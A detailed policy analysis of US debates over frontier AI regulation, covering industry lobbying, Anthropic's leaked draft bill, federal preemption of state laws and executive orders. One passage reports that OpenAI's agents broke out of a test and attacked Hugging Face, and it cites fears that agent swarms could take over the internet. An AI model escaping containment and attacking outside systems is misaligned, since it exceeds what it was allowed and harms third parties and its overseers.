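When the Future of Life Institute called for a pause in March 2023, the AI researchers Timnit Gebru and Emily Bender and two co-authors replied that its letter focused on hypothetical dangers. They called for attention to worker exploitation, the taking of data and the concentration of power. House Democrats who opposed SB 1047 the following year made a similar complaint.

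Critics also say that the emphasis on catastrophe suits the companies, because warnings about superintelligence advertise how powerful their models are and can lead to laws that barely affect products already on sale. California's SB 53 gives this argument some support. It counts only mass casualties or huge damage from a single incident as catastrophic, so a chatbot that contributed to children's deaths in separate incidents would not qualify. The Obernolte–Trahan draft gave critics another reason for suspicion because it offered federal audits of frontier developers in exchange for suspending state laws such as AB 2013.

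Safety groups reply that governments can deal with several risks at once, as Dan Hendrycks of the Center for AI Safety argued in 2023. Most also rejected the exchange in the Obernolte–Trahan draft. Emma Hoes and Fabrizio Gilardi of the University of Zurich tested one part of the dispute in survey experiments with 10,800 people, published in 2025. Headlines about AI catastrophe made people more worried about catastrophe but no less worried about immediate harms. Committee hearings and donors' money are more limited than people's capacity to worry, so the experiments can't settle whether a focus on catastrophe diverts them from immediate harms.

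By 2026 the two camps were working together more openly. In August, Public Citizen's *Big Tech Sends Hypocritical AI 'Warning' Letter* attacked a letter in which OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and other companies warned about AI, and accused them of fighting safeguards at the same time. Yet in September Public Citizen signed the safety groups' Senate letter, which called the catastrophic risks substantial. It seems to doubt the companies' sincerity rather than the danger.

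The ARI (2026) letter also borrowed from the consumer groups, accusing AI companies of "releasing products that endanger users". But it left child chatbot rules out of its minimum demands and did not mention discrimination, copyright or workplace surveillance, so the consumer and family groups that signed it set aside several of their own priorities. These omissions may explain why the ACLU, EPIC and AI Now did not sign, but they may have had other reasons or not been invited.

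In October, progressive groups also took up AI safety in the election campaign. A letter from Guardrails Action warned candidates to expect "active, mobilized opposition" if they would not commit to safety regulation, according to *Progressive groups lay out AI demands for candidates* (Gold, 2026).

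## What the AI companies ask Congress for

The AI companies want different laws, though consumer groups and conservative critics often treat them as a single opponent. When Amodei called for a slower pace of AI development in September 2026, the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Microsoft, along with Elon Musk, agreed within hours. *AI: Dario’s ‘Pacing 2.0’* (Parekh, 2026) reports that Jensen Huang, the chief executive of the chipmaker Nvidia, disagreed.

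### Chips, open models and state laws

Nvidia sells the processors that other companies use to train models, so it cares most about export rules. In 2025 it opposed the GAIN AI Act, which would have made chipmakers offer advanced chips to American buyers before selling them to China. Microsoft, a very large buyer of Nvidia's chips, supported the bill, as did Anthropic. Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, has also opposed state-by-state regulation of AI.

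Microsoft once wanted much stricter rules for AI models, and its 2023 paper *Governing AI* proposed licences for the most capable ones. By May 2025, Microsoft's president, Brad Smith, was talking to senators mainly about electricity, skilled workers and exports.

Google told the White House in March 2025 that Congress should override state rules on frontier AI development. It also wanted the freedom to train models on copyrighted material, and it argued that developers shouldn't be held responsible for customers' misuse of their models.

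Meta is known in AI for letting anyone download its models, and it has resisted rules that would make a developer responsible for what happens afterwards. In July 2025 it refused to sign the European Union's voluntary code for general-purpose AI, which Google, Microsoft, OpenAI and Anthropic signed. According to Axios' *Anthropic ramps up lobbying spending amid AI policy fights* (2026), Meta's recent lobbying reports cover children's online safety, privacy, AI transparency and energy, while Anthropic's cover export controls, cybersecurity and safety standards.

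### How OpenAI's position changed

In May 2023 OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, suggested that Congress create an agency to license powerful models. Over the next two years OpenAI opposed California's SB 1047 and asked the White House to exempt companies from state laws if they voluntarily worked with federal testers. In May 2025 Altman told Senator Ted Cruz that a heavy-handed system of prior approval would be "disastrous".

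In August 2025, while California was considering SB 53, OpenAI asked Governor Gavin Newsom to treat companies as complying with state rules if they had signed the European code or a federal testing agreement. By December, OpenAI supported New York's RAISE Act.

OpenAI's *A blueprint for democratic governance of frontier AI* (June 2026) asks for a national framework based on the state frontier laws, a stronger CAISI, and a plan to prepare government and society for AI-assisted attacks. Chris Lehane, OpenAI's chief global affairs officer, calls the approach "reverse federalism" in *The US is advancing AI safety through state and federal action* (2026), meaning that states agree on similar rules and Congress then turns them into a national standard.

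OpenAI wanted CAISI, a civilian office, to oversee frontier models, but a presidential order had put the National Security Agency in charge of evaluating risks, according to SiliconANGLE's *In policy paper, OpenAI diverges from White House on AI safety* (2026). Tech Jacks Solutions' *OpenAI's Federal AI Blueprint* describes a federal body that could assess models and recommend fixes but not block a release.

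OpenAI already complies with the state laws it wants Congress to copy, so a national version would require little change from it and could free it from stricter state laws later. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) warns that Congress could override state laws immediately, while the tests and certified assessors meant to replace them would take years to put in place.

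### The subpoenas to OpenAI's critics

OpenAI's relations with advocacy groups got much worse in 2025. Musk was suing the company over its plan to restructure, and Encode had filed a brief supporting his attempt to block it. OpenAI then sent subpoenas to at least seven nonprofits that had criticised it, including Encode, the Future of Life Institute and a small watchdog called the Midas Project.

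Nathan Calvin, Encode's general counsel, made his subpoena from OpenAI public in October 2025. He wrote that a sheriff's deputy had served it at his home one evening in August, while Encode was campaigning for SB 53. The subpoena asked about Musk, but it also demanded Encode's communications about the bill. Calvin said that Musk did not fund Encode and that OpenAI was using its lawsuit with Musk to intimidate its critics. Tyler Johnston of the Midas Project said he would gladly have answered a question about funding. OpenAI had instead asked whom his group had talked to about the company's restructuring.

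Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, replied that Encode had chosen to involve itself in the case. He said that several groups had attacked the restructuring soon after Musk sued, and that this gave the company good reason to ask who was paying them. He called subpoenas a normal part of litigation and denied that OpenAI had opposed SB 53, saying it had only wanted the bill to fit with other rules.

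Kwon's account explains the questions about Musk's money reasonably well, but it doesn't really explain why OpenAI needed Encode's messages about a state safety bill. Joshua Achiam, a senior OpenAI employee, wrote publicly that "this doesn't seem great".

### How Anthropic came to ask for binding rules

Anthropic began asking for stricter rules over the same period. It had been lukewarm about SB 1047 but endorsed SB 53 a year later. In *Policy on the AI Exponential*, Amodei explains that the company at first supported only transparency because nobody knew what form the risks would take, and a detailed law might have created pointless paperwork and missed the real dangers. By June 2026 he thought the dangers were clear enough for rules like those for aircraft, under which tests would be mandatory and the government could keep unsafe models off the market. He pointed to Claude Mythos Preview,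 an Anthropic model that had found thousands of serious software vulnerabilities.

Anthropic's *Advanced AI Framework* (2026) proposes rules for companies that train models with more than 10²⁵ operations and either earn over $500 million a year from AI or spend over $1 billion a year on AI research and development. That computing threshold is a tenth of the one in the state laws, so the rules would probably cover many of the Claude models that those laws miss.

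Covered companies would test for four dangers: biological weapons, cyberattacks, loss of control, and automated AI research that makes the other three worse. They would publish a risk report every six months, and an independent evaluator would publish a review of it. The government could rate evaluators and assign the best ones at random, so that companies couldn't choose lenient ones. Companies would have 15 days to report serious incidents, the same deadline as in California.

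The framework also recommended that Congress not preempt state laws unless the federal regime at least matched the framework's strongest measures, and even then only on the specific subjects it covered.

### The draft bill that leaked

On 16 October 2026 Politico published a confidential draft bill that Anthropic had been showing to congressional offices. A spokesperson told Politico that the draft "represents the proposals outlined in Anthropic's Advanced AI Framework", according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Quietly Pitches Congress a Draft AI Safety Bill, Politico Reports* (2026). The draft included some of the framework's proposals but was weaker than the framework in several places.

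Under the draft, evaluators would register with the Commerce Department and certify their own qualifications. A developer could pay its evaluator, as long as the fee didn't depend on the result. If an evaluator found that a model could help someone build a biological weapon, and the danger was imminent, the evaluator would have to tell Commerce within 72 hours of finishing its assessment.

To have the model withdrawn, Commerce would then have to petition a federal court and show a foreseeable, imminent risk of over $1 billion in damage, or of death or serious injury to more than 50 people. According to Hashim, the court would decide "without deference" to Commerce or the evaluator, and would have to consider how an order might harm the developer, its users and the public. In *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash*, Stanciuc (2026) adds that no other agency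 or official could suspend a model.

The draft would also have overridden state laws on public disclosure, outside evaluation and incident reporting for frontier models, but not those on child safety or civil rights.

Safety advocates objected to almost all of this. Calvin said the draft made him "viscerally angry". He pointed out that the court would have to weigh the harm of blocking a model but not the harm of leaving it in use. Bullock said, as he had about Illinois's audits, that evaluators would compete to be the least demanding. Hashim, who writes for the AI policy publication Transformer, noted that Commerce could never set standards for evaluators or decide what counts as a safe model. With the state laws gone, only Congress could tighten the rules.

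Hashim did find parts of the draft better than the FRONTIER Act, the main House bill at the time. The draft had good provisions on companies' security and covered both automated AI research and models that escape containment.

He thought Anthropic was mainly protecting itself from an unpredictable administration. That seems plausible, since the government had forced the company to withdraw Fable 5 four months earlier. But the court requirement would have protected every other frontier developer, including any that deserved to be stopped.

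The $1 billion threshold is hard to reconcile with Anthropic's own warnings. In July, OpenAI's agents broke out of a test and attacked the AI platform Hugging Face. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) accepted that nobody was hurt and that the damage was minimal, but feared that a similar swarm of agents might be able to take over the whole internet within 6 to 12 months. Commerce would have struggled to prove an imminent billion-dollar risk from the July incident alone, so under the draft it might have had to wait for a worse incident before acting.

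### Anthropic's reply

Anthony Cimino, who runs Anthropic's federal lobbying, answered the critics in a statement reproduced in *Anthropic Does Not Understand Why Its Draft Bill Was Unacceptable and Troubling* (Mowshowitz, 2026). Cimino said that lawmakers had asked to see the framework as a bill, and that the text left out some things Anthropic wanted. He promised to revise the preemption clause so that states could still set standards for evaluators and regulate a lab's ability to shut down a model. He said the damage threshold came from California law, but that it was "probably time to re-evaluate" it.

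Cimino also said that the draft would not replace the government's export controls, so it might not have prevented another order like the one against Fable 5. He defended the role of the courts, because a power to halt a model could be abused. But he agreed that the bar shouldn't be so high that the government could never use it, and he compared the power with emergency orders against workplace hazards.

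Zvi Mowshowitz, a blogger who follows AI policy, replied that workplace safety law lets officials get a temporary order without first notifying the employer. He also thought the comparison understated the danger, since some AI accidents might be irreversible. He would let the government stop a model first and argue in court afterwards.

Amodei went further than Cimino in December. He said that he had not read the text himself and that his staff had exceeded their task, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic CEO Says Team Turned AI Framework Into Federal Legislative Text* (2026). He also conceded that the preemption clause was too broad and that the document should not have looked like a finished bill, according to 凤凰网科技's *一边训练Claude，一边给AI“踩刹车”？* (2026). In October, by contrast, the company's spokesperson had called the draft "sensible policies we believe Congress should act on".

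### Amodei's November outline

By then Amodei had published tougher proposals. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) lists five elements for a federal law: risk assessments, outside testing, evaluators working inside the labs, a limit on how fast AI can improve AI, and the power to hold back models whose safeguards lag behind their abilities. He still opposes a general pause, which he considers infeasible and undesirable.

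| | Framework, June 2026 | Leaked draft, October | Outline, November |
|---|---|---|---|
| Outside evaluators | Government standards, possibly licences | Self-certified | Government testers or licensed firms, plus evaluators inside the lab |
| Blocking a model | Several options, including court action | Commerce must persuade a court | Government may block releases and internal training, under a defined procedure |
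| State frontier laws | Override only for a federal law at least as strong | Override on disclosure, evaluation and incidents | States free to go further in most areas |
| Automated research | Test for it and report the risk | Some safeguards | Waiting period of perhaps 60 to 90 days |

Labs increasingly use their newest model to help build the next one, a process known as recursive self-improvement. The most unusual part of Amodei's plan would make a company wait before using a significantly more capable model this way, and an agency could lengthen the wait.

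*Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"* (Lifland, 2026) estimates that the waiting period would delay the full automation of AI research by about two months if it began in January 2027 and covered every improvement. That figure is the median from a model with very wide uncertainty. Eli Lifland, who works at the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, supports the waiting period but wants a longer one. He thinks that making the risks very small would take years of slowdown and probably an agreement with China.

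Amodei also rejected shielding companies from lawsuits in exchange for obeying the federal law, according to passages quoted in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* (Mowshowitz, 2026). Other companies might like that trade.

### Altman and Brockman's limits on capability

On the same day, 30 November, Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, proposed that labs agree on limits to how far AI may exceed human ability. A lab would have to show that its safeguards were adequate before passing each limit, and the limits would change over time. They said they would rather never build superintelligence than give up human control, The Next Web reported in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* (2026).

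Limits of this kind need a way to measure capability. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, suggested perplexity, which measures how badly a model predicts text. A model that always gives the correct next word fragment a probability of one in eight has a perplexity of 8, which falls to 4 if the probability rises to one in four. A limit would therefore be a score that models may not go below without further safeguards.

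Anthropic's chief science officer, Jared Kaplan, replied four days later that the measure misses much of what makes a model capable and is easy to game. A lab could stop improving its model's text prediction and use more reinforcement learning instead, which could make the model better at hacking, for example, while its perplexity stayed the same. Kaplan still published Anthropic's figures and offered to work on the idea. The proposal is less developed as a request to Congress than Amodei's, because it starts with an agreement among the labs.

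### Would the companies' proposals hurt their rivals?

Sacks called Amodei's November plan regulatory capture, Axios reported in *AI leaders beg* (2026). Critics of the industry have a related worry. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, points out that Anthropic is winning the race whose speed Amodei wants to help set. One way to test the charge is to ask who would pay for each provision:

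| Provision | Cost to the company proposing it | Cost to others |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's 10²⁵ threshold with a revenue or spending test | Brings in more of its own models | Covers other large labs; spares small ones |
| Evaluators inside the lab | Low, because Anthropic already has them | Higher for labs that have kept outsiders out |
| 60- to 90-day wait | High while Anthropic leads | Lower for labs that are behind |
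| Tighter chip export controls | Low | High for Nvidia and Chinese labs |
| Court petition and preemption in the leaked draft | Saves it trouble | Saves other labs trouble too; states lose power |
| OpenAI's national version of the state laws | Low | Low for labs that already comply |

Anthropic's framework would exempt smaller developers through revenue and spending tests, so Sacks's complaint that a 10²⁵ threshold would burden them doesn't apply to it. A well-funded newcomer with no product could still face the full rules.

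The waiting period is poor evidence for his charge. Amodei says that American labs are rarely more than a few months apart, so a 90-day wait could erase most of the leader's advantage. According to Parekh, Anthropic has also voluntarily adopted a 14-day wait, delayed its next model by at least six weeks and moved more than 100 technical staff to safety work. But Amodei calls these steps experiments, so the company can drop them. Its shares also rose about 8% in early trading on the news.

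Sacks has a better case on export controls, which would hurt Anthropic's Chinese competitors and do Anthropic little harm. The framework's security rules could also help Anthropic commercially. They would require large developers to protect their model weights, the numbers that make up a trained model. Some of Anthropic's rivals publish their weights, which would be hard to reconcile with that requirement. Both measures have serious security arguments behind them, so a benefit to Anthropic doesn't prove that it proposed them for commercial reasons.

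The leaked draft fits a different kind of capture, because its most criticised clauses would have made every large lab harder to regulate and would not have hurt rivals. *We cannot under any circumstances let AI firms govern the future* (Merchant, 2026) accuses Anthropic of trying to write its own laws, and the draft supports that complaint better than it supports Sacks's.

Much would also depend on how Congress defined "significantly greater capabilities" in the November plan. If the phrase meant better than a company's own previous model, every large lab would have to wait after each big advance. If it meant better than any model on the market, only the company with the leading model would have to wait.

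## Should federal law override state AI laws?

The preemption clause in Anthropic's leaked draft was one of many attempts to override state AI laws. Members of Congress and the White House have tried repeatedly since May 2025, but Congress has passed none of their proposals. The first would have suspended most state AI laws for ten years. Later ones were narrower, and the three main frontier AI bills under discussion in early December 2026 would all leave stronger state laws in force.

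### The ten-year moratorium

House Republicans put the first proposal to override state AI laws in the One Big Beautiful Bill Act, the 2025 tax and spending package. It would have barred states for ten years from enforcing laws that "limit", "restrict" or "regulate" AI models, AI systems or automated decision systems, according to the Future of Privacy Forum. States could have kept laws that made AI easier to build or use. The proposal contained no federal safety rules to replace the state laws it would have suspended.

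The House passed the package by 215 votes to 214 on 22 May 2025. That vote is poor evidence of support for the moratorium, because the package also contained Trump's tax cuts. Marjorie Taylor Greene, a Georgia Republican, voted for the package and later said she hadn't known the moratorium was in it.

The Senate took up the package through budget reconciliation, which excludes measures with no real effect on the budget. Cruz therefore rewrote the moratorium so that states would have to suspend their AI laws to get a share of a new $500 million fund. Forty state attorneys general had already objected to the House version, and 17 Republican governors now objected too.

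In late June Blackburn agreed with Cruz to shorten the moratorium to five years and exempt laws on child safety and performers' likenesses. The exemption covered only laws that did not place an "undue or disproportionate burden" on AI. Critics said a company could claim that almost any law imposed such a burden, and Blackburn dropped the deal about a day later. Early on 1 July the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove the moratorium. Only Thom Tillis, a North Carolina Republican, voted to keep it.

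The contest was closer than the final vote. Republicans held 53 seats, so four of them could remove the moratorium if every Democrat joined them, and Blackburn, Hawley and Susan Collins of Maine already opposed it. Once the deal had collapsed, supporters had little reason to vote to keep a measure that was going to lose, and Cruz himself voted to remove it. The Senate was plainly unwilling to suspend state laws and put nothing in their place, but the vote is much weaker evidence of how many senators would accept preemption in exchange for federal rules.

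### The defence bill

Supporters tried again within months with H.R. 5388, a House bill introduced in September 2025 that never reached the floor. It combined a national AI framework with a moratorium on state laws restricting AI in interstate commerce, according to an index entry at GovInfo.

In November, House Majority Leader Steve Scalise considered adding preemption to the annual defence bill, and Trump publicly backed the idea. A letter published by the Office of Rep. Matsui (2025) urged the leaders of both chambers to refuse, citing the 99–1 vote. Hawley, Governor Ron DeSantis of Florida and the 280 state lawmakers who wrote to Congress also opposed the plan.

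In early December, Scalise gave up trying to put preemption in the defence bill, saying the bill was not the best place for it. Congress passed the bill that month without preemption. The bill did include provisions on how the military and intelligence agencies assess and use AI, according to Tech Policy Press' *December 2025 US Tech Policy Roundup*.

Neither chamber voted on the idea, so its exact support is unknown. Its sponsors had a harder task than in July. The defence bill needed 60 votes in the Senate, so Democrats could threaten to block it, and leaders of both parties wanted the bill passed by the end of the year. A rider that divided Republicans and united Democrats put the whole bill at risk.

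### The December 2025 order

Trump then acted without Congress, signing Executive Order 14365 on 11 December 2025. The order told the attorney general to form an AI Litigation Task Force with the "sole responsibility" of challenging state AI laws. States with "onerous" AI laws would also lose access to some federal broadband money, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026). That money was what remained of each state's share of a $42.5 billion programme after the state had paid for building networks.

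Alan Butler, who runs EPIC, wrote that the president has no authority to "eliminate" state laws. That is correct, but the order could still lead a legislature to repeal its own law if it fears a lawsuit or the loss of federal money.

The administration's legal position is fairly weak. Congress has passed no general AI statute for state laws to conflict with, so the Justice Department has to rely on broader arguments, such as the dormant Commerce Clause. The Supreme Court rejected pork producers' challenge to a California law on that ground in 2023. On funding, Congress normally sets the conditions for federal grants, and the 2021 law that created the broadband programme does not mention state AI rules.

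The order also sought help from the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces the federal ban on deceptive business practices. On 1 July 2026 the FTC voted 2 to 0 to seek comments on a proposed policy statement. Broadband Breakfast reported that, under the statement, a law like Colorado's original AI Act would be "impliedly preempted to the extent it conflicts with a federal regulatory scheme". EPIC replied that the FTC has no authority to preempt state law. Even a final statement would only set out the agency's view, which a court could reject.

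The lawsuits from xAI and the Justice Department over Colorado's AI Act came closest to testing these theories, but the state replaced the law before any court ruled on them. As of late November, no court had ruled in a task force case or on the FTC's theory.

The lawsuits probably sped up Colorado's retreat, but it had other causes. Governor Jared Polis had expressed doubts about the original law when he signed it in 2024, and the legislature had already postponed it once.

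### The March 2026 framework

The order also asked Trump's advisers to recommend a federal law. The White House published their framework on 20 March 2026. It called for a "minimally burdensome national standard" and recommended that Congress stop states from regulating AI development. States would keep their general laws, their zoning powers and control over their own use of AI.

Companies had been asking for something similar on transparency, with a single federal rule instead of several state ones, according to Bloomberg Government's *Lawmakers Push a Bipartisan AI Rules Bill*. EPIC called the framework "light on protection and heavy on promotion of dangerous AI systems".

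Unlike the moratorium, the framework offered some federal policy in return for preemption, but it was only a set of recommendations. A bill based on it would need Democratic votes to pass the Senate, and Democrats would want more in return than a light standard.

### Development and use

The Great American AI Act, a June 2026 draft by Obernolte and Trahan, offered Democrats more. It would have imposed federal duties on frontier developers in exchange for a three-year ban on state laws "specifically regulating the development" of AI models. States would have kept their laws on deploying, distributing or using AI, as well as general laws and common-law remedies such as negligence suits, according to eWeek's *AI Regulation Preemption Bill Could Reshape Enterprise Compliance*.

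The draft defined development as what a developer does to a model before deployment. According to Bullock, that includes choosing training objectives, training or fine-tuning the model, and deciding whether it is safe enough to release. A state could therefore have banned landlords from using AI to reject tenants because of their race, but it probably could not have told a developer how to train the model to avoid such results.

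Many laws are harder to sort. Two California laws that Trahan's office discussed, according to Roll Call, show why.

California's AB 2013 requires developers to publish a summary of their training data. It doesn't tell them which data to use, and they can write the summary after training has finished, so California could argue that publishing it is not one of the acts in the draft's definition. But Trahan's office said the draft would override the law, and Bullock thought so too. A court would probably have agreed, because the duty is about training and falls on whoever trained the model.

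SB 942 requires large providers of generative AI to mark the images, video and audio their systems produce, and to offer the public a free tool for detecting such content. The tool requirement would have had a good chance of surviving, because people use the tool after a model's release. Trahan's office said the draft would override a portion of the law on watermarking. But whether watermarking counts as development or deployment could depend on how a company does it. Adding a hidden watermark with separate software each time a model makes an image looks like deployment, while training the model to produce the watermark itself is development.

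The clause's reach would also have depended on the word "specifically". Congress has sometimes preempted state laws "relating to" a subject, which can cover a law with only a loose connection to it. At the other extreme, the federal law on spam email preempts state laws that "expressly" regulate commercial email, so courts look at a state law's wording. Bullock placed the June draft between the two, though he still expected courts to look past a law's wording to its practical effect.

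Lawyers disagreed about which state laws the draft would override. In *US Federal*, the law firm DLA Piper expected laws on companion chatbots to survive. Bullock was less sure about those that might require retraining a model, such as Idaho's Conversational AI Safety Act. He also thought the draft would override Colorado's new, weaker AI law and some of California's privacy rules on automated decisions.

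Even the draft's effect on state frontier AI laws confused people. The Washington Examiner reported that the draft would leave Illinois's SB 315 in force, while Trahan's office said the bill would "federalize" the California, New York and Illinois laws. The draft did not distinguish between federalizing a law and preempting it.

### Why neither party embraced the June draft

House Democrats' AI commission rejected the draft on the day it came out. Its leaders, Ted Lieu of California, Valerie Foushee of North Carolina and Josh Gottheimer of New Jersey, said the bill "does not meet the enormity of the moment", according to Roll Call's *Rush to regulate AI divides Democrats in Congress* (2026). The AFL-CIO, the country's largest federation of unions, also opposed the preemption clause.

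More than 200 state lawmakers from 42 states argued in a letter that the clause was too broad. It could override laws on models trained on copyrighted work or child abuse material, and laws against building AI that discriminates against workers or homebuyers, according to Route Fifty's *Worries mount about another state AI law preemption*. The lawmakers also expected technology companies to use the clause in court against laws that its sponsors had meant to spare. Bullock's reading of the case law suggests this fear was reasonable.

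Democrats also had a tactical reason to refuse an unfavourable deal, because they expected to gain power soon. Lieu said the commission would have its own framework ready by the end of the year, for when Democrats controlled the House.

Republican leaders were unenthusiastic for other reasons. Scalise told reporters he would look to the House Energy and Commerce Committee and its chairman, Brett Guthrie of Kentucky, rather than to Obernolte, for AI legislation. He wanted preemption of "bad local policies" but did not specify which laws it should cover or how long it should last.

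The draft would have expired after three years and left states free to regulate how businesses use AI, so it offered Republicans who wanted a single national market much less than the 2025 moratorium. In return, they would have had to accept mandatory audits, which the industry association NetChoice called "aggressive". Scalise did not publicly call the draft too narrow, but these limits help explain why it failed to win over its natural supporters.

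Bullock wrote that the draft was a real compromise, "which means that everyone hates it". Within days, Trahan said she was open to changes (Bloomberg Government, *Bipartisan AI Framework Open to Changes, Key House Democrat Says*, 2026).

### From a freeze to a floor

Obernolte and Trahan spent about seven weeks revising the text. In July they introduced its frontier provisions as the FRONTIER Act, with two more sponsors from each party, according to LegiScan's *FRONTIER Act* (2026).

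The new clause would have stopped states from imposing "new substantive obligations" on AI developers for transparency about catastrophic risk, outside audits and incident reports. The *Section-by-Section Summary* from the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan (2026) lists what states would keep, including general laws, rules for companies and people who use AI, and laws protecting minors. AB 2013 and SB 942 would probably have survived, since neither is about catastrophic risk.

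This was close to the one-to-one preemption Bullock had asked for. The summary names California's SB 53, New York's RAISE Act and Illinois's SB 315 as the clause's targets. The word "new" is puzzling, because all three were already law when the sponsors introduced the bill. A state could argue that the clause spares existing laws, and a company could reply that "new" means any duty beyond the federal ones.

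The federal rules would also have covered different companies. They would have required only developers with revenue above $50 million and at least $1 billion in AI spending over three years to publish a safety plan. The state laws instead set the threshold at $500 million in annual revenue.

A developer with $600 million in revenue that had spent $700 million on AI over three years and trained a model above the 10²⁶ threshold would have to publish a safety plan under California law. The FRONTIER Act as introduced would not have required a plan, and it would probably have stopped California from requiring one. A company with only $60 million in revenue but $1.2 billion in AI spending would have had to publish a plan under the federal bill but not under California law.

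Public Knowledge, a consumer group that works on technology policy, backed the bill, according to a press release on Capitol Releases. Americans for Responsible Innovation was less satisfied, and published a statement titled *FRONTIER Act Improves on Prior Proposal, but Requires Critical Changes* (2026).

Two months later, the Senate negotiators working with Thune, Cruz and Klobuchar were still considering a draft that would override state AI laws, Stan reported. The House sponsors moved the other way. On 19 November, after the midterms, Trahan published a new summary calling for "floor preemption", under which state laws more protective than the federal one would remain in force.

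The SAFE AI Act's sponsors published their outline the same day. Rep. Sara Jacobs called it "a floor – not a ceiling", according to her office. Maloy, her Republican co-sponsor, said it left room for Utah to set its own safeguards. Schiff's MONITOR Act would not override stronger state laws either, as Hashim, Irwin and Ford reported in December.

| Proposal | State laws it would override | For how long | Federal rules in return |
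|---|---|---|---|
| Moratorium, as the House passed it in May 2025 | Most laws restricting AI models, AI systems or automated decisions | Ten years | None on safety |
| Great American AI Act, June 2026 | Laws "specifically regulating the development" of AI models | Three years | Transparency, incident reports and audits |
| FRONTIER Act, as introduced in July 2026 | Developers' duties on catastrophic-risk transparency, audits and incident reports | The sponsors' summary gives no end date | Similar duties, heavier for bigger spenders |
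| Revised FRONTIER Act, SAFE AI Act and MONITOR Act, early December 2026 | None that are stronger than the federal rules | Not applicable | Evaluations and power to block dangerous models |

If federal law set a floor that states could exceed, someone would have to decide which law is stronger. Suppose a federal law gave companies 15 days to report an incident and fined them up to $1 million for each day they were late. A state law might give them 72 hours but cap the total fine at $1 million, making its deadline stricter and its penalty weaker. A court that compared the two laws as a whole could strike down the state law, while a court that compared them rule by rule would let the 72-hour deadline stand.

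A federal floor also gives companies little of what they wanted from preemption, because they would still have to follow the strictest state's rules. States would lose almost nothing, since a state rule weaker than the federal one has little effect. Democrats can therefore support the December bills more easily, but the bills will be harder to pass in the Senate, where some Republicans will expect a concession on state laws.

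### Do differing state laws do much damage?

Supporters of preemption often cite the number of AI bills in the states, where legislators introduced more than 1,000 in 2025. The National Conference of State Legislatures counted only about 100 measures adopted that year. The Institute for Family Studies' count of 276 enacted bills is higher, but it includes budgets for AI research. Many of the bills that pass have little effect on developers, and only three states have passed laws specifically for frontier developers.

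Bills that fail can still cost companies money, because companies pay lawyers and lobbyists to follow and fight them. But that is mainly a cost of politics, and a federal floor would not remove it.

The best-known estimates of the cost of a patchwork of state laws are forecasts. In 2022 ITIF predicted that 50 different state privacy laws could cost businesses $98 billion to $112 billion a year outside their home states. About 20 states have since passed general privacy laws, many based on a common template, so ITIF's scenario has not happened. Privacy laws also cover far more businesses than frontier AI laws do.

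Any estimate of compliance costs should separate the cost of regulation from the cost of differences between state laws. Suppose a developer spends $2 million complying with California's law and another $200,000 each on adapting its documents for New York and Illinois, for a total of $2.4 million. A federal law that replaced all three and imposed the same duties as California's would save it $400,000. If the federal law also required a $1 million audit, the developer would spend $3 million, more than it spent complying with the three state laws.

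Each frontier law probably adds little cost for now. CSIS sees an emerging consensus around publishing safety frameworks, and where the three laws differ, a company can usually follow the strictest. For example, a company that meets the shortest deadline for reporting an incident meets all three.

Companies can't comply with every state's law by following the strictest one when the laws contradict each other. If one state required companies to keep chatbot conversations for inspection and another required them to delete the same conversations, no single policy would satisfy both. Such conflicts are more likely in rules on privacy, discrimination and speech than in the frontier laws. Preemption aimed only at frontier laws would therefore remove some of the state laws least likely to conflict.

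There are a few signs of companies withholding products because of state laws. Sony does not sell its robot dog Aibo in Illinois because of the state's law on biometric data. After Illinois restricted AI therapy in 2025, the maker of the therapy app Ash blocked users there. Both companies kept selling elsewhere, so the rest of the country was largely unaffected. Supporters of Illinois's therapy law would say it was meant to keep such apps out.

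The best-known withdrawal of a frontier model, Anthropic's Fable 5, followed a federal order. OpenAI and Anthropic still have their headquarters in San Francisco. These facts are only weak evidence that state laws on frontier models are harmless, since a large company can't easily give up access to California's workers and customers. The evidence would also miss any startup that never launched because of legal costs.

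### What data would settle it

Frontier developers could provide the most useful figures by disclosing what they spent complying with their first state law and with each additional one. Congress could then see how much a uniform rule would save. Regulators would need to check the numbers, because companies that want preemption have a reason to inflate them.

Lawyers could also list the pairs of state AI laws where no single product can obey both. A long list would support broad preemption, but if there were only a few conflicts, that would suggest Congress could fix those and leave the other laws alone.

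Researchers could test whether state AI laws keep products away by recording when AI companies launch each feature in each state, before and after a law takes effect. If features arrived months later in states with new AI laws than in similar states without them, that would greatly strengthen the claim that a patchwork of state laws slows innovation. Companies usually release frontier models nationwide on the same day, so for those models researchers would have to compare release dates with those in other countries, and many other things could explain a difference.

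Congress would also need to know what the state laws achieve. California is due to begin publishing anonymised summaries of developers' incident reports in 2027. States will have a good argument for keeping their laws if those reports reveal dangers that federal officials had missed, but duplicate reporting will be harder to defend if federal testers already knew about nearly all the dangers reported.

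## Should oversight rest on presidential agreements or on statute?

While Congress argued about overriding state laws, the executive branch began to influence which frontier models companies could release. In 2026 it did this without new legislation, using an executive order, export controls, a private request and a voluntary accord. Adam Conner works at the Center for American Progress, a think tank close to the Democratic Party. In *The Many Open Questions* (2026), he calls the result a "de facto" licensing system, in which companies need permission in practice although no law requires it.

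### The June order and the unpublished framework

The administration changed course after Anthropic announced in April 2026 that its Mythos model was exceptionally good at hacking. The White House abruptly postponed an order on such models in late May, then Trump signed a nearly identical one on 2 June (Lennett 2026, *Trump Signs Previously Shelved AI Executive Order*). A critic quoted in *Trump signs executive order for AI testing* said the only major change was to cut the government's review from 90 days to 30.

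Executive Order 14409, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), gave agencies 60 days to develop a classified test of how well AI models can hack. The director of the National Security Agency (NSA) decides which models are capable enough to count as "covered frontier models". Developers may then give the government access to such a model for up to 30 days before they share it with "trusted partners", whom they choose together with the government. They might not release the model to the public until later.

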